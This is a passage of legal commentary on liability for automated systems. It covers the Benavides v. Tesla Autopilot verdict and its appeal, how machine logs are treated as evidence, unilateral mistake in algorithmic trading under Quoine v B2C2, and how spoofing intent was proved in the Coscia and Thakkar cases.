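Tesla agreed that the car had detected the Tahoe and correctly identified it as a hazard outside the lane. But it argued that the car did so only in "shadow mode", in which software runs in the background to collect data for future features and cannot brake or steer. Tesla said that connecting this software to the brakes would have been dangerous, because the car would sometimes have braked for things that were not there and might have caused other crashes.

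If that is right, "the car detected a pedestrian" is true but misleading. The software that tracked Elaine Herzberg in the Uber crash was also driving the car, while the software that identified the Tahoe in the Tesla crash had essentially no control over the brakes. The record showed that the information was available inside the car, but it could not show that a careful designer in 2019 would have let the car act on it. Alan Moore, one of the plaintiffs' experts, acknowledged that he had never concluded that the emergency braking should have triggered.

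The other two arguments did not depend on what the car had detected ahead, and they were probably stronger. One car on sale in 2019, the Cadillac CT6, used maps to restrict its system to suitable roads (geofencing), and four had cameras that monitored the driver. Tesla cited these small numbers as evidence that its design was normal for the industry, but they are also evidence that alternatives existed.

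### The foot on the accelerator

Tesla's main defence was that McGee alone had caused the crash. He was speeding in the dark, looking at the floor, with his foot on the accelerator. Tesla argued that no car in the world would have stopped "when the driver was telling it to 'go'". It had tested the top-rated cars of 2019 and found that none would have avoided the crash.

McGee's own words supported much of this. He told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He later testified that he knew it was his job to notice stop signs, and accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, about 11 seconds at his speed. He also testified that he expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car. As Stempel (2025) reported for Reuters, Bloom relied partly on that expectation when she ruled that McGee's carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible.

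Both sides agreed that Autopilot stayed engaged, at least in part, because McGee never pressed the accelerator more than 20% of the way down. They disagreed about whether pressing it had disabled the automatic braking.

Tesla also argued that McGee was in control because the car had registered his hands on the wheel throughout the last 20 seconds. But he was looking for his phone at the time, which is fairly good evidence for the plaintiffs' claim that hands on a wheel are a poor measure of attention. That was also a theme of NHTSA's investigation EA22-002.

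### From "defective" to "Tesla knew"

What the car detected on the night of the crash could not show what anyone at Tesla had known beforehand, so the plaintiffs needed other evidence of that knowledge.

Some of the evidence concerned McGee himself, who had 23 "strikeouts", or lockouts from Autopilot for inattention, in three months of ownership. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and continued using Autopilot. In its order, the court accepts that Tesla "recorded" this misuse and did not significantly restrict his access. But unless someone at Tesla had looked at McGee's record, it supports constructive knowledge at most.

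Evidence of earlier crashes was more direct. Tesla conceded that it knew of eight in which an inattentive driver had been using Autopilot's steering. Courts normally require earlier accidents to be "substantially similar" before a jury can hear about them, because jurors may otherwise assume that a product with many accidents must be defective. Bloom found that the plaintiffs had not shown this similarity for the eight crashes, but she admitted them because Tesla had formally conceded the facts. She applied a looser test to a group of crashes in an NHTSA report and admitted those only to show that Tesla had notice of a possible problem. She told the jury not to infer from the earlier crashes that the car was defective.

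Tesla argues that the appeals court for Florida requires the strict test even when the purpose is to prove notice. That seems right as a general description of the cases Tesla cites. A manufacturer might learn very little about any one flaw from a dozen crashes with different causes. But if the alleged flaw is that Autopilot lets drivers stop paying attention, the crashes may not need to have much else in common.

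Bloom excluded or limited other evidence of Tesla's knowledge before the jury deliberated. She excluded the NTSB's opinions and findings of cause from an earlier crash report. She had allowed some of Elon Musk's public statements about Autopilot because they might have shaped what ordinary buyers expected, but ruled that they could not support punitive damages because McGee had never heard them. The remaining evidence of knowledge was how Tesla had developed Autopilot and responded to the crashes it knew about.

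Tesla's defence helped to prove part of the plaintiffs' case. To show that it had been careful, the company stated that its engineers had considered that drivers might stop paying attention or use Autopilot on unsuitable roads, and it cited the strikeout system, introduced in 2016, as one of its responses. But the same statement shows that Tesla had foreseen the kind of misuse that occurred on Card Sound Road. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about whether Tesla had done enough about that risk or had disregarded it.

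### The verdict

On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla liable for a defective design and inadequate warnings. It valued the harm at $129 million, with $70 million for Angulo and $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents. Angulo's figure was $16 million more than his lawyers requested. The jurors assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, so Tesla's share was $42.57 million. McGee was not a defendant in this trial because the plaintiffs had sued him separately and settled.

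The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. These applied only to Tesla, so McGee's share of the fault did not reduce them. The verdict against Tesla totaled $242.57 million.

Most of the jury's findings did not require proof that Tesla knew anything:

| Finding | Proof of Tesla's knowledge |
|---|---|
| Defective design | None. The car was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger |
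| Inadequate warnings | Florida courts require only that the risk was known or knowable at the time |
| 33% of the fault | None |
| Punitive damages | Clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence |

Florida's statute defines intentional misconduct as going ahead despite actual knowledge that the conduct is wrong and that injury is highly probable. It defines gross negligence as conduct so reckless that it amounts to "conscious disregard or indifference" to people's lives or safety. Either is enough for punitive damages, so the $200 million award does not establish that Tesla actually knew its car was defective.

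Florida also normally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. The cap is higher if a manager who made policy actually knew how dangerous the conduct was and the company acted solely for unreasonable financial gain. According to Tesla's motion, the plaintiffs gave up trying to prove that a higher cap applied. They may have thought it unnecessary, because three times the full $129 million in compensatory damages is $387 million. Tesla argues that the cap should be three times its own share, or $127.71 million.

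### What shows that a maker knew of a defect

In an earlier trial, *Molander v. Tesla*, a jury in Riverside County, California, found for Tesla in October 2023. A Model 3 had left a highway at 65 mph and hit a palm tree, killing its owner, Micah Lee, and seriously injuring two passengers. The plaintiffs claimed that Autopilot had suddenly turned the wheel. Tesla replied that Lee had been drinking and that it was unclear whether Autopilot was on.

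According to Reuters, the plaintiffs' lawyer showed the jury an internal Tesla analysis from 2017 that listed an "incorrect steering command" as a potential problem. Tesla said its engineers had listed things that could theoretically go wrong and then designed the system to prevent them, and that the document did not identify a defect. The jury voted nine to three that the car had no manufacturing defect.

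The verdict doesn't settle what such a document proves, because without a defect there was nothing for Tesla to have known about. Tesla's explanation of the document is plausible. Engineers are supposed to write down possible failures, and it would be perverse for the law to treat each one as an admission that the product is defective. The analysis would have been much more damaging if there had also been reports of cars swerving and nobody had acted on them.

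A Florida appeals court considered knowledge more directly in February 2025. Jeremy Banner had died in the 2019 crash at Delray Beach, when his Model 3 drove under a lorry's trailer about ten seconds after he switched on Autopilot. His estate asked to add a claim for punitive damages, citing eight similar incidents, government warnings and Tesla's alleged failure to fix the problem. The trial judge allowed the claim.

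The appeals court reversed the trial judge. In *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner*, Judge Kuntz (2025) explained that punitive damages in Florida require negligence as serious as criminal manslaughter. The court held that the evidence did not meet this standard because it did not show that Tesla knew, or reasonably should have known, that its driver assistance was "likely to cause death or great bodily injury". Autopilot was state of the art, met industry and regulatory standards, and came with repeated warnings against misuse.

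The Banner court required knowledge that harm was likely. Tesla certainly knew that some drivers had crashed while using Autopilot, and it may well have known that more would, as the maker of any large fleet does. But eight crashes are weak evidence that it knew harm was likely, unless someone also shows how often people used the system safely.

### The appeal

Federal judges hearing a claim under state law must normally follow the state's appeals courts, so *Banner* is probably Tesla's best argument against the $200 million. Before the trial, Bloom distinguished *Banner* because it concerned only whether the estate could plead punitive damages, and because it seemed to include no evidence of what Tesla knew, of other manufacturers avoiding the danger, or of Tesla's ability to fix the defect.

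Tesla replied that the estate had gathered evidence before making its request, and that evidence too weak to justify a claim must also be too weak to win one. The opinion supports the first point, since Kuntz refers several times to the record and the evidence. Bloom's distinction is more persuasive on what other manufacturers could do. The Banner court reasoned that Tesla could not be liable for failing to provide technology "that did not exist", but Tesla acknowledged in its motion that the Cadillac had geofencing and that four models had driver-facing cameras. The distinction would be harder to apply to automatic braking for objects outside the lane.

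Bloom rejected all of Tesla's post-trial requests in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, and business groups filed briefs supporting it in July. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to punish. A coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects to what it sees as a new duty to install features that were not standard. The attorneys general of the three states asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least apply the lower cap, according to Electrek. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

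### How a log becomes evidence

US appeals courts have held that purely machine-generated output is not hearsay, because the federal rules define hearsay in terms of statements by a person. On that reasoning, a line in a car's log that reads "class: pedestrian" would not be hearsay, even though nobody can question the car. By contrast, a witness generally cannot tell the jury, "A bystander told me there was a pedestrian in the road", because the bystander is not in court for the other side to question.

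In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that a map pin was not hearsay because a computer program had placed it automatically from coordinates. Border agents had arrested a man who said he was on the Mexican side at the time. Prosecutors used a Google Earth image with a digital pin, labelled with coordinates, just north of the border. The court reasoned that if a person had placed and labelled the pin, it would have been a human assertion and therefore hearsay. The court recognised that machines can malfunction or be tampered with, but left this to the rules on authenticity, which require evidence that the process gives accurate results.

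The Eleventh Circuit took a similar approach in *United States v. Lamons* (2008), where the evidence was a phone company's automatic record of calls. The court accepted that people design every machine and so influence its output, but it attributed these records to the machine because people had so little to do with producing them. The same reasoning should cover most of a car's log, but not an engineer's email summarising the log, which is a person's statement and needs an exception to the hearsay rule.

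This leaves reliability as the main issue, and a label is harder to verify than a phone record. The label "pedestrian" is the software's estimate, which depends on the examples its developers trained it on and the confidence threshold for applying the label. A party can show that the log is authentic and unaltered without showing that the label was correct.

Jurors also can't read a raw log, so an expert has to explain it. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the judge must first find that the expert has enough data and has applied reliable methods to it. An expert could accurately tell the jury either that the Tesla "detected a pedestrian" or that a background program had labelled an object outside the lane. Experiments would have to show whether the wording changes verdicts, but lawyers clearly think it matters. In *Benavides*, the parties agreed before trial that the Tesla had "detected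 a pedestrian", and Tesla then had to explain why this meant less than it seemed to.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses, but it is less clear what standard applies when a party offers a machine's conclusion without an expert. According to the law firm Proskauer, the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a proposed Rule 707 for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. Under the proposal, machine-generated evidence that would count as expert testimony if it came from a human would have to meet Rule 702's reliability standards.

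Many commenters found the term too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that, taken literally, it would cover any computer printout. Judge Furman (2026), the committee's chair, wrote in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the committee had redrafted the rule in May 2026 to cover products of "artificial intelligence" instead. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional cases a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. A party would also have to give notice before using such evidence.

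The committee did not send this version out for public comment. It planned to consult technology experts at its autumn meeting, partly to find out whether a new rule was needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

Rule 707 would have made little difference in *Benavides*, where both sides had experts. It might also not cover many ordinary log entries. The draft defines artificial intelligence broadly enough to include software that labels objects on a road, but the rule applies only to conclusions that would need an expert if a human gave them. Since anyone can testify that they saw a pedestrian, a lawyer could argue that a car's "pedestrian" label falls outside the rule, even though no ordinary witness could explain how the software reached it.

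## Contract rulings on trades made by computers

Software that sells insurance or currency can commit its owner to a deal, because courts judge an agreement mostly by how each side's conduct looks to the other. But a deal sometimes fails because of what one side knew, and the court then has to find a person who knew it. That is difficult when two programs made the deal while nobody was watching.

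### Early cases on agreement by machine

In October 1969, a State Farm computer issued a car insurance renewal covering a crash that had already happened. Alfred Bockhorst's policy had lapsed in August. At about 12:45 a.m. on 4 October, he had a crash that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque for the premium and told State Farm's local agent about the crash. The agent forwarded the cheque without mentioning the crash. The computer, which had no information about it, reinstated the policy from 12:01 a.m., about 44 minutes before the crash.

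In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Bockhorst* (1972), State Farm had refused to pay after its computer issued a renewal policy. Under Kansas law, an insurer waives its right to refuse cover only if it knows the facts and gives up the right intentionally, and State Farm argued that an automatic process could not amount to such a waiver. The US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit ruled against the company, writing, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault". It held that State Farm knew the facts because its claims staff had heard about the accident before the renewal notice went out, even though the division that ran the computer had not. It found the intention in the act of issuing the policy.

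State Farm's staff knew about the crash. It is harder to show that the company intended to cover it, since nobody there had chosen to, and the employees who looked into it doubted that the policy applied. In effect, the court called the result intentional and made the company bear the cost of its own data-entry mistakes.

Australia's highest court seemed to take the opposite view of machines in *Kennison v Daire* (1986). Kennison had closed his bank account but kept the card, and used it to take $200 from a cash machine that was offline and would pay anyone with a card and its PIN. He argued that the bank had consented through its machine, but the judges held that a cash machine is not human and cannot consent to the withdrawal, so taking the money was theft, according to Mondaq's *My ATM overpays can I keep it*. The same reasoning ruled out fraud, because a machine has no mind to deceive,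 although New South Wales law now extends deception to machines, as Stacks Law Firm's *Was the man who made a bank withdrawal of $2 million* explains.

The two rulings can be reconciled. The bank had set up its machine to pay people like Kennison, just as State Farm had set up its computer to renew policies like Bockhorst's. But Kennison must have realised that the bank did not want to give money to someone with no account, while Bockhorst had told the agent everything.

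An English court went further towards accepting that a machine can make a contract in *Software Solutions Partners* (2007), a dispute over VAT. Taxation's *Electronic risk* (2007) reports that the customs authority had ruled that a company's software could "assess and accept risk" on behalf of insurers. After a broker typed in a customer's details, the software used criteria the insurers had agreed in advance to calculate quotes, determine whether the risk was acceptable and generate the policy. The court held that an insurer was bound even if it did not know the policy existed. It compared the software to a ticket machine in a car park, where the owner makes an offer by leaving the machine ready to take money.

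### The password change and the "deep price"

The dispute in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) began with an incomplete password change. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and also acted as a market-maker on it, constantly offering both to buy and to sell so that others could trade. By its own estimate, it did about 98% of the exchange's market-making. Its "Quoter" program fetched prices from other exchanges and used them to place orders. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed several passwords but forgot to update the Quoter program, so it lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders in the market for ether and bitcoin. No alert went out, because the notification was turned off. Over the next six days, trading gradually used up the remaining orders.

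B2C2, an English company, also traded there. Maxime Boonen, one of its directors, had written almost all of its trading software, which set prices partly from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Without a fallback, the software would have stopped running when there were too few orders, so Boonen had given it a "deep price" for selling ether of 10 bitcoin per ether, compared with a market rate of about 0.04. He had started with a very high number, reduced it to 50 and then settled on 10.

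On the night of 19 April, the exchange's software calculated from the depleted list of orders that two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed, so it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. B2C2's offers were by then the cheapest, and the programs made 13 trades at 9.99999 or 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received roughly 3,090 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. The exchange had sold about 3,000 bitcoin on behalf of Pulsar, which owned 13.5.

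Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible". A risk statement on its website allowed it to cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that the statement was not part of the contract. Quoine's main remaining defence was that Pulsar and Tomita had made a mistake and that B2C2 could not take advantage of it.

### Unilateral mistake

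A mistake is unilateral when only one party to the contract makes it. Singapore law has two versions of the defence of unilateral mistake. At common law, the contract is void, as if it had never existed, if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake or was wilfully blind to it. Equity is a more flexible set of rules that courts developed to prevent injustice. Under equity, constructive knowledge of the mistake is enough, but the other party must also have behaved unconscionably. The contract is then voidable, which means it stands until a court sets it aside.

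At common law, at least, the mistake must concern a term of the contract and not merely the circumstances. The classic example is *Smith v Hughes* (1871), in which a racehorse trainer agreed to buy a farmer's oats and then refused them because they were new. The sale was valid if the farmer knew only that the trainer believed the oats were old, but not if the farmer knew that the trainer thought he was being promised old oats.

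In *Quoine*, however, nobody on either side knew that the trades were happening. As far as the appeal judges were aware, no court had considered unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading before. Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, two legal academics who criticised the trial ruling, pointed out that traders who use software never know about the other side's mistake when the contract is made. If only their knowledge at that moment counted, they could never lose on this ground, "which cannot be correct".

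### Whose mind the trial judge examined

The Singapore International Commercial Court (2019) heard the case first. Quoine wanted the judge to ask what the traders would have known and agreed if they had met that night on the floor of an exchange. B2C2 argued that only knowledge at the time of the contract counted, which helped its case because it had none then. According to Low and Mik's article on Oxford Law Blogs (2019), Quoine also suggested treating the algorithms as the parties' legal agents that had the programmer's knowledge.

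The judge found the imaginary meeting "wholly artificial" and would not treat the software as an agent, because it did only what its programmer had told it to do. But he agreed with Quoine that the programmer's knowledge mattered. He compared the software with a kitchen blender, which serves the purpose of the person who puts in the ingredients and switches it on. The person who switches on trading software may not know what it will do, so the judge looked to the programmer instead.

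The judge also separated the software's behaviour from the programmer's purpose. The court asked the expert witnesses whether B2C2's software "was able to determine" that few orders were left, or that its own offers might trigger forced purchases by other customers. "Determine" here seems to mean little more than "detect". When Quoine's expert also inferred what the software's author had intended, the judge ruled that the author's intention was a question for the court.

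### The majority's test

Four of the five appeal judges kept the focus on the programmer. They agreed that the programs had made valid contracts, even though the parties did not know beforehand whether there would be any trades or at what price. JD Supra groups this part of the ruling with *Software Solutions Partners* and the car park case. Clifford Chance's *Legal considerations around smart contracts* (2021) calls it apparently nonsensical for the majority to hold that the contracts were "made" when the parties set their programs running. This seems to misread the majority, who wrote that each contract came into being when one algorithm accepted the other's offer, and who considered earlier events only to find out what people knew.

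The courts looked back to the programmer because B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. A court could therefore trace an output back to the instruction that produced it, and then to the person who wrote that instruction and their reasons for writing it.

The trial judge considered only what the programmer knew when writing the code. The Singapore Court of Appeal extended the period to the moment of the contract, as WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* notes. The majority therefore also counted what "the person running the algorithm" learned after the code was written. Otherwise, a trader who discovered a fault at another firm and let an existing program keep running to profit from it would have been protected.

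Low and Mik objected that a programmer cannot know about a future mistake. The majority replied that the programmer need only foresee the type of mistake, not its details. A court should ask whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that anyone who accepted the offer would do so by mistake, and whether the programmer meant to exploit that mistake.

In the next paragraph, the majority put the test more loosely, requiring only that the programmer contemplated, or ought to have contemplated, that a mistake "might arise" and designed the algorithm to exploit it. A programmer who expects some buyers to be mistaken and others merely desperate would meet this looser test but not the strict one. WongPartnership's summary gives the strict version, while *Algorithmic contracts* gives something closer to the loose one. The loose version is probably more useful, because hardly any price is so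 extreme that only a mistaken person could accept it.

### Boonen's reasons and his email

The majority first doubted that there had been a relevant mistake. Both programs had worked as designed and produced the prices they were supposed to produce in such conditions. Pulsar and Tomita were mistaken only about the circumstances, because they had assumed that the exchange would not fail. This defeated the common law defence. The judges left open whether equity covers such mistakes and went on to consider what Boonen had known.

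The trial judge had accepted most of Boonen's account. Boonen said the deep price kept the software running when it had no other orders to work from, and protected B2C2 if a trade happened in strange conditions. He called it a "circuit breaker" for when "the unfathomable actually crystallises". He knew that the list of orders might become empty, and that somebody's error could be one reason. But he thought trades at the deep price were unlikely, and he had not considered in any detail how they might come about or thought about customers who traded with borrowed ether. He had changed B2C2's code on 13 April, the same day as Quoine's password error, but the judge accepted this was a coincidence.

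The judge called the deep price opportunistic rather than purely defensive, since B2C2 stood to profit if the unlikely happened, but "in no respect sinister". The majority saw no reason to disturb these findings. They wrote that Boonen would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events" to know about the customers' mistake in advance.

Quoine argued that Boonen must have realised there had been a mistake, relying on an email he sent at 6:15 on the morning after the trades with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". The majority replied that the email showed what he thought after the trades, when it was too late to matter, and that his surprise counted in his favour. Someone who had planned to exploit such an error would presumably not have urgently alerted Quoine to it.

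That is a fair inference about why Boonen had chosen the price, but the email is even stronger evidence that anyone who looked at these trades would have recognised an error.

### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He agreed that nobody had been mistaken about a term, so he relied on equity. His main objection was that the majority had left out the evidence that normally matters most. If a seller quotes a price per pound when they mean per piece, a buyer who knows the state of the market can recognise the slip. The programmer test leaves out the state of the market on the night of the trade and depends instead on what Boonen believed about his price in the abstract at least ten months earlier, when he could not realistically have foreseen this particular breakdown.

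Lord Mance asked instead what a reasonable trader would have thought if they had known what was happening. In his view, a court should be able to set the contract aside if that trader would at once have seen a fundamental error. He had evidence of how a real trader reacted. Boonen testified that when he first saw the trades, he thought something incredible must have happened in the market overnight. Because B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges, Lord Mance reckoned that this thought "cannot have lasted more than a second". Boonen then wrote the email, which the trial judge had not mentioned in his ruling.

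Lord Mance wrote, "Computers are outworkers, not overlords". People who leave their trading to software accept some risk, but in his view they do not accept every result of an obvious malfunction. He also thought it unconscionable for B2C2 to keep a windfall that it had immediately recognised as an error, even if it had done nothing wrong to cause it.

The majority's best reply was that the traders had chosen to deal without a final check by a human, and could have bargained for one. This has some support in evidence from Quoine's witnesses that Nasdaq, the New York and London stock exchanges and several cryptocurrency exchanges can cancel clearly erroneous trades. The trial judge excluded that evidence as irrelevant because those exchanges had written the power into their rules and Quoine had not. But if so many exchanges have such rules, traders probably expect somebody to reverse trades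 like these.

Lord Mance accepted that better terms could have prevented the problem, but said this was also true of many cases in which courts give relief for mistake or misrepresentation. He did not think Quoine's carelessness should be decisive, since the same question would arise if a mouse had eaten through the cable to the Quoter program. He preferred equity partly because it can protect innocent third parties. B2C2's software had already resold just under a third of the bitcoin before Quoine reversed the trades, but nobody argued that this should prevent the reversal.

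His test works well for a price 250 times the market rate. It would be harder to apply to a price twice the market rate on a volatile night, when reasonable traders might disagree about whether the price came from an error or a panic. Traders would also have to wait for a court to rule on whether such a deal was binding.

### One trade under both tests

Suppose silver costs $30 an ounce, and Ana has written a deterministic program to sell it. When there are too few other offers to calculate a price, the program offers silver at $3,000 an ounce, so that it can keep running without selling too cheaply. One night, while Ana and Ben are both asleep, a fault at the exchange removes everyone else's offers. Ben's program, which buys at the best price available, pays Ana $300,000 for 100 ounces worth $3,000.

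The majority would ask why Ana chose $3,000. She had a sensible reason and was not trying to catch anyone out, so the sale stands. Lord Mance would ask what a trader who saw the sale and the silver market would have thought. The trader would have recognised an error immediately, so Ben can cancel. Changing the facts shows how narrow the disagreement is:

| What happened | Majority's test | Lord Mance's test |
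|---|---|---|
| The original story | Sale stands | Ben can cancel |
| Ana chose $3,000 to catch buyers whose software had gone wrong | Ben can cancel | Ben can cancel |
| Ana woke at 2 a.m., before the sale, saw the fault and left her program running to profit from it | Ben can cancel | Ben can cancel |
| A sudden shortage had pushed silver to $2,900 on every exchange | Sale stands | Sale stands |

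Ben's right to cancel under the majority's test also depends on whether equity covers mistakes about circumstances, which the majority did not decide.

The tests give different results when the programmer had an innocent reason for the price and nobody noticed the fault in time. Lord Mance's test needs market data from the night of the trade, while the majority's depends on Ana's testimony and her old design notes. Ben's lawyers would quote those notes if they included a line such as "this might catch someone whose software has failed".

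This gives programmers an awkward incentive not to think through what might go wrong. It helped Boonen that he "did not turn his mind in any detail" to how a trade at the deep price might happen. A more careful programmer would have listed the possible causes, including other people's errors, and might then have had to explain the list in court, as Tesla did with its engineers' list of potential steering faults in *Molander*. The majority also referred to what a programmer ought to have contemplated, which limits the problem, but Ben would still have to show that Ana meant to exploit the mistake.

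### Why the test depends on determinism

The trial judge expected the law to develop as computers replaced more human actions, particularly where a computer creates artificial intelligence and so might be thought to have "a mind of its own". Kingsley Napley (2019) wrote that the case might have been much harder if B2C2's software had set its own price limits. The difficulty, as *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* explains, is that each step a deterministic program takes goes back to a decision by its programmer, while some machine-learning systems can give different outputs for the same input.

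The Singapore Court of Appeal's test works when a person chose the rule that produced the price, whether or not the software always gives the same output. If Boonen had told his software to add a small random amount to the deep price, it would no longer have been deterministic, but a court could have examined his reasons for choosing 10 bitcoin just as easily. A neural network whose settings no longer change can give the same output every time, although no person chose that output. The court came closer to this distinction when it added that B2C2's software could not "develop its own responses to varying conditions".

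Suppose Ana had instead trained a system to make as much money as possible, and it had learned from past data that asking for $3,000 during exchange faults was profitable. The majority could not ask why the programmer chose that price, because no programmer chose it. A court could still ask whether Ana knew, or should have known, that the system might learn to exploit faults, and whether she left it running for that reason. If she had no idea, the sale would probably stand, even though the system did what a dishonest programmer would have told it to do. The result under Lord Mance's test would be the same as before, because that test does not depend on how the software arrived at its price.

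The programmer test may be difficult to apply even to conventional software. Boonen had written nearly all of the code, was a director of the company and could explain his reasons in court. But many firms use software written by a large team or bought from a supplier who knows nothing about their trades. The majority referred to both programmers and the person running the algorithm, but did not explain whose knowledge counts if the programmer works for another company.

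British judges and law reformers have been fairly relaxed about these problems. In a 2018 patent case, Lord Briggs of the UK Supreme Court said that courts already know how to identify the governing mind of a corporation and "will no doubt be able to do the same for robots". SCL's *Explainable machine learning* (2020) quotes this but notes that the issue had not yet come before the UK courts. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a court can look for a corporation's mind among its people, who have no equivalent inside a robot.

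The Law Commission used the facts of *Quoine* as an example in its 2021 advice on smart contracts, which are agreements that software carries out automatically. *Smart contracts* (Castle, 2022) reports that the Commission found the common law generally flexible enough to deal with them. Legal Futures' *No need for new laws on smart contracts, Law Commission says* describes a proposal by the Commission that courts interpret a term written in code by asking what it would mean to a "reasonable coder". This test would help when the parties disagree about what the code means, but it would not have helped Quoine, because a reasonable coder would have read Boonen's deep price as an instruction to offer ether at 10 bitcoin each.

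## Market enforcement against trading algorithms

In *Quoine*, the judges examined a programmer's reasons when deciding whether a sale should stand. Regulators and prosecutors often need the same kind of evidence to tell market manipulation from honest trading, because the orders can look the same in both cases.

### Why spoofing requires intent

Spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel, usually to move the price. Judge Ripple (2017), in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, gives the example of a trader who wants to buy corn futures at $3.00 a bushel when the market price is $3.05. The trader places a small order to buy at $3.00 and then large orders to sell at $3.04, $3.03 and so on. Other traders see what looks like heavy selling, and the price falls. Once the small order goes through at $3.00, the trader cancels the large ones. The trader can then do the reverse to sell at a higher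 price.

Congress banned spoofing in 2010 and defined it as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Without the word "intent", the ban would cover a great deal of normal trading. Coscia's lawyers told the court that high-frequency traders, whose computers trade in fractions of a second, cancel 98% of their orders. A lawful "fill-or-kill" order, for example, is cancelled automatically unless the exchange can execute all of it immediately. Ripple distinguishes lawful traders, who want their orders to go through in some circumstances, from spoofers, who never do.

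### How prosecutors proved Coscia's intent

Michael Coscia, a futures trader, commissioned two programs and ran them for about ten weeks in 2011. In one sequence, he offered to sell five copper contracts slightly above the market price. His program then placed large orders to buy at rising prices, and the five contracts sold. Next it placed an order to buy five contracts one price step lower and large orders to sell 184. The price fell, he bought his five, and the program cancelled the large orders. The sequence took about two-thirds of a second. He repeated it tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million.

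A jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. On appeal, he argued that the evidence did not prove intent. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, disagreed, holding that the jury could infer his intent from the circumstances.

The design of the programs was part of that evidence. They cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, or when the small order was filled, or when another trader filled part of a large order. The timer proves little by itself, since an honest trader's program may also withdraw a price that is out of date. Cancelling after a partial sale is harder to explain, because someone who really wants to sell 50 contracts has no obvious reason to withdraw the other 40 as soon as ten have sold. When officials asked Coscia why only the large orders had this protection,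 he replied, "That's just how it was programmed." At trial he added that it reduced his risk, which he thought was common sense.

The programmer, Jeremiah Park, gave a more damaging explanation when he testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. Unlike the programmer in *Quoine*, Park was a contractor, and his testimony was evidence of Coscia's reasons for wanting the program.

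Prosecutors also showed how unusual the trading was:

| Measure | Coscia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Large orders filled, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Large orders filled, Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% | About 52% of his small orders |
| Large orders open for more than one second | 0.57% | 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders |
| Average order size as a share of average trade size | 1,592% | 91% to 264% for other traders |

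The contrast between the trader's small and large orders is much stronger evidence than a high cancellation rate, because everyone cancels often, but here the same person placed both sizes in the same market at the same time. On the Chicago exchange, a small order was about 445 times as likely to be filled as a large one. A compliance director from the Intercontinental Exchange testified that traders normally place orders of roughly one size and cancel them at one rate.

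These figures describe what the programs did, but could not prove on their own why Coscia wanted them to do it. Ripple accepted that no single piece of evidence necessarily established spoofing, but found that the evidence as a whole easily supported the verdict.

### Why the case against Jitesh Thakkar failed

Software that reveals its user's intent might also be evidence against its developer. Prosecutors tried to use it this way against Jitesh Thakkar, whose company wrote software for Navinder Sarao, a London trader who spoofed the market for futures on the S&P 500 share index.

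Sarao wanted his large orders to stay open long enough to move the market without anyone trading against them. According to Perkins Coie, a law firm that followed the trial, prosecutors said he asked Thakkar for a "back-of-the-book" function, which kept his large orders last in line. He paid Thakkar's company about $24,000. Prosecutors alleged that he then used the software for more than 1,000 spoofed transactions that cost other traders and investors about $10 million.

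Prosecutors charged Thakkar with conspiracy and two counts of aiding and abetting spoofing. Judge Robert Gettleman acquitted him of conspiracy mid-trial. Steptoe's *Law360 Quotes Stacie Hartman on Spoofing Prosecutions* reports that the judge ruled prosecutors had presented no evidence from which jurors could find a conspiracy between Thakkar and Sarao. Hartman, a defence lawyer, predicted that the other charges would be "a real challenge" to prove, since the jury would consider the same evidence.

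The remaining charges depended on whether Thakkar knew that Sarao would use the software to spoof. The jury deadlocked 10–2, according to Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019), with the majority reportedly favouring acquittal. Prosecutors decided not to retry him, and the judge permanently dismissed the case on 23 April 2019, according to Law360's *USA v. Thakkar*.

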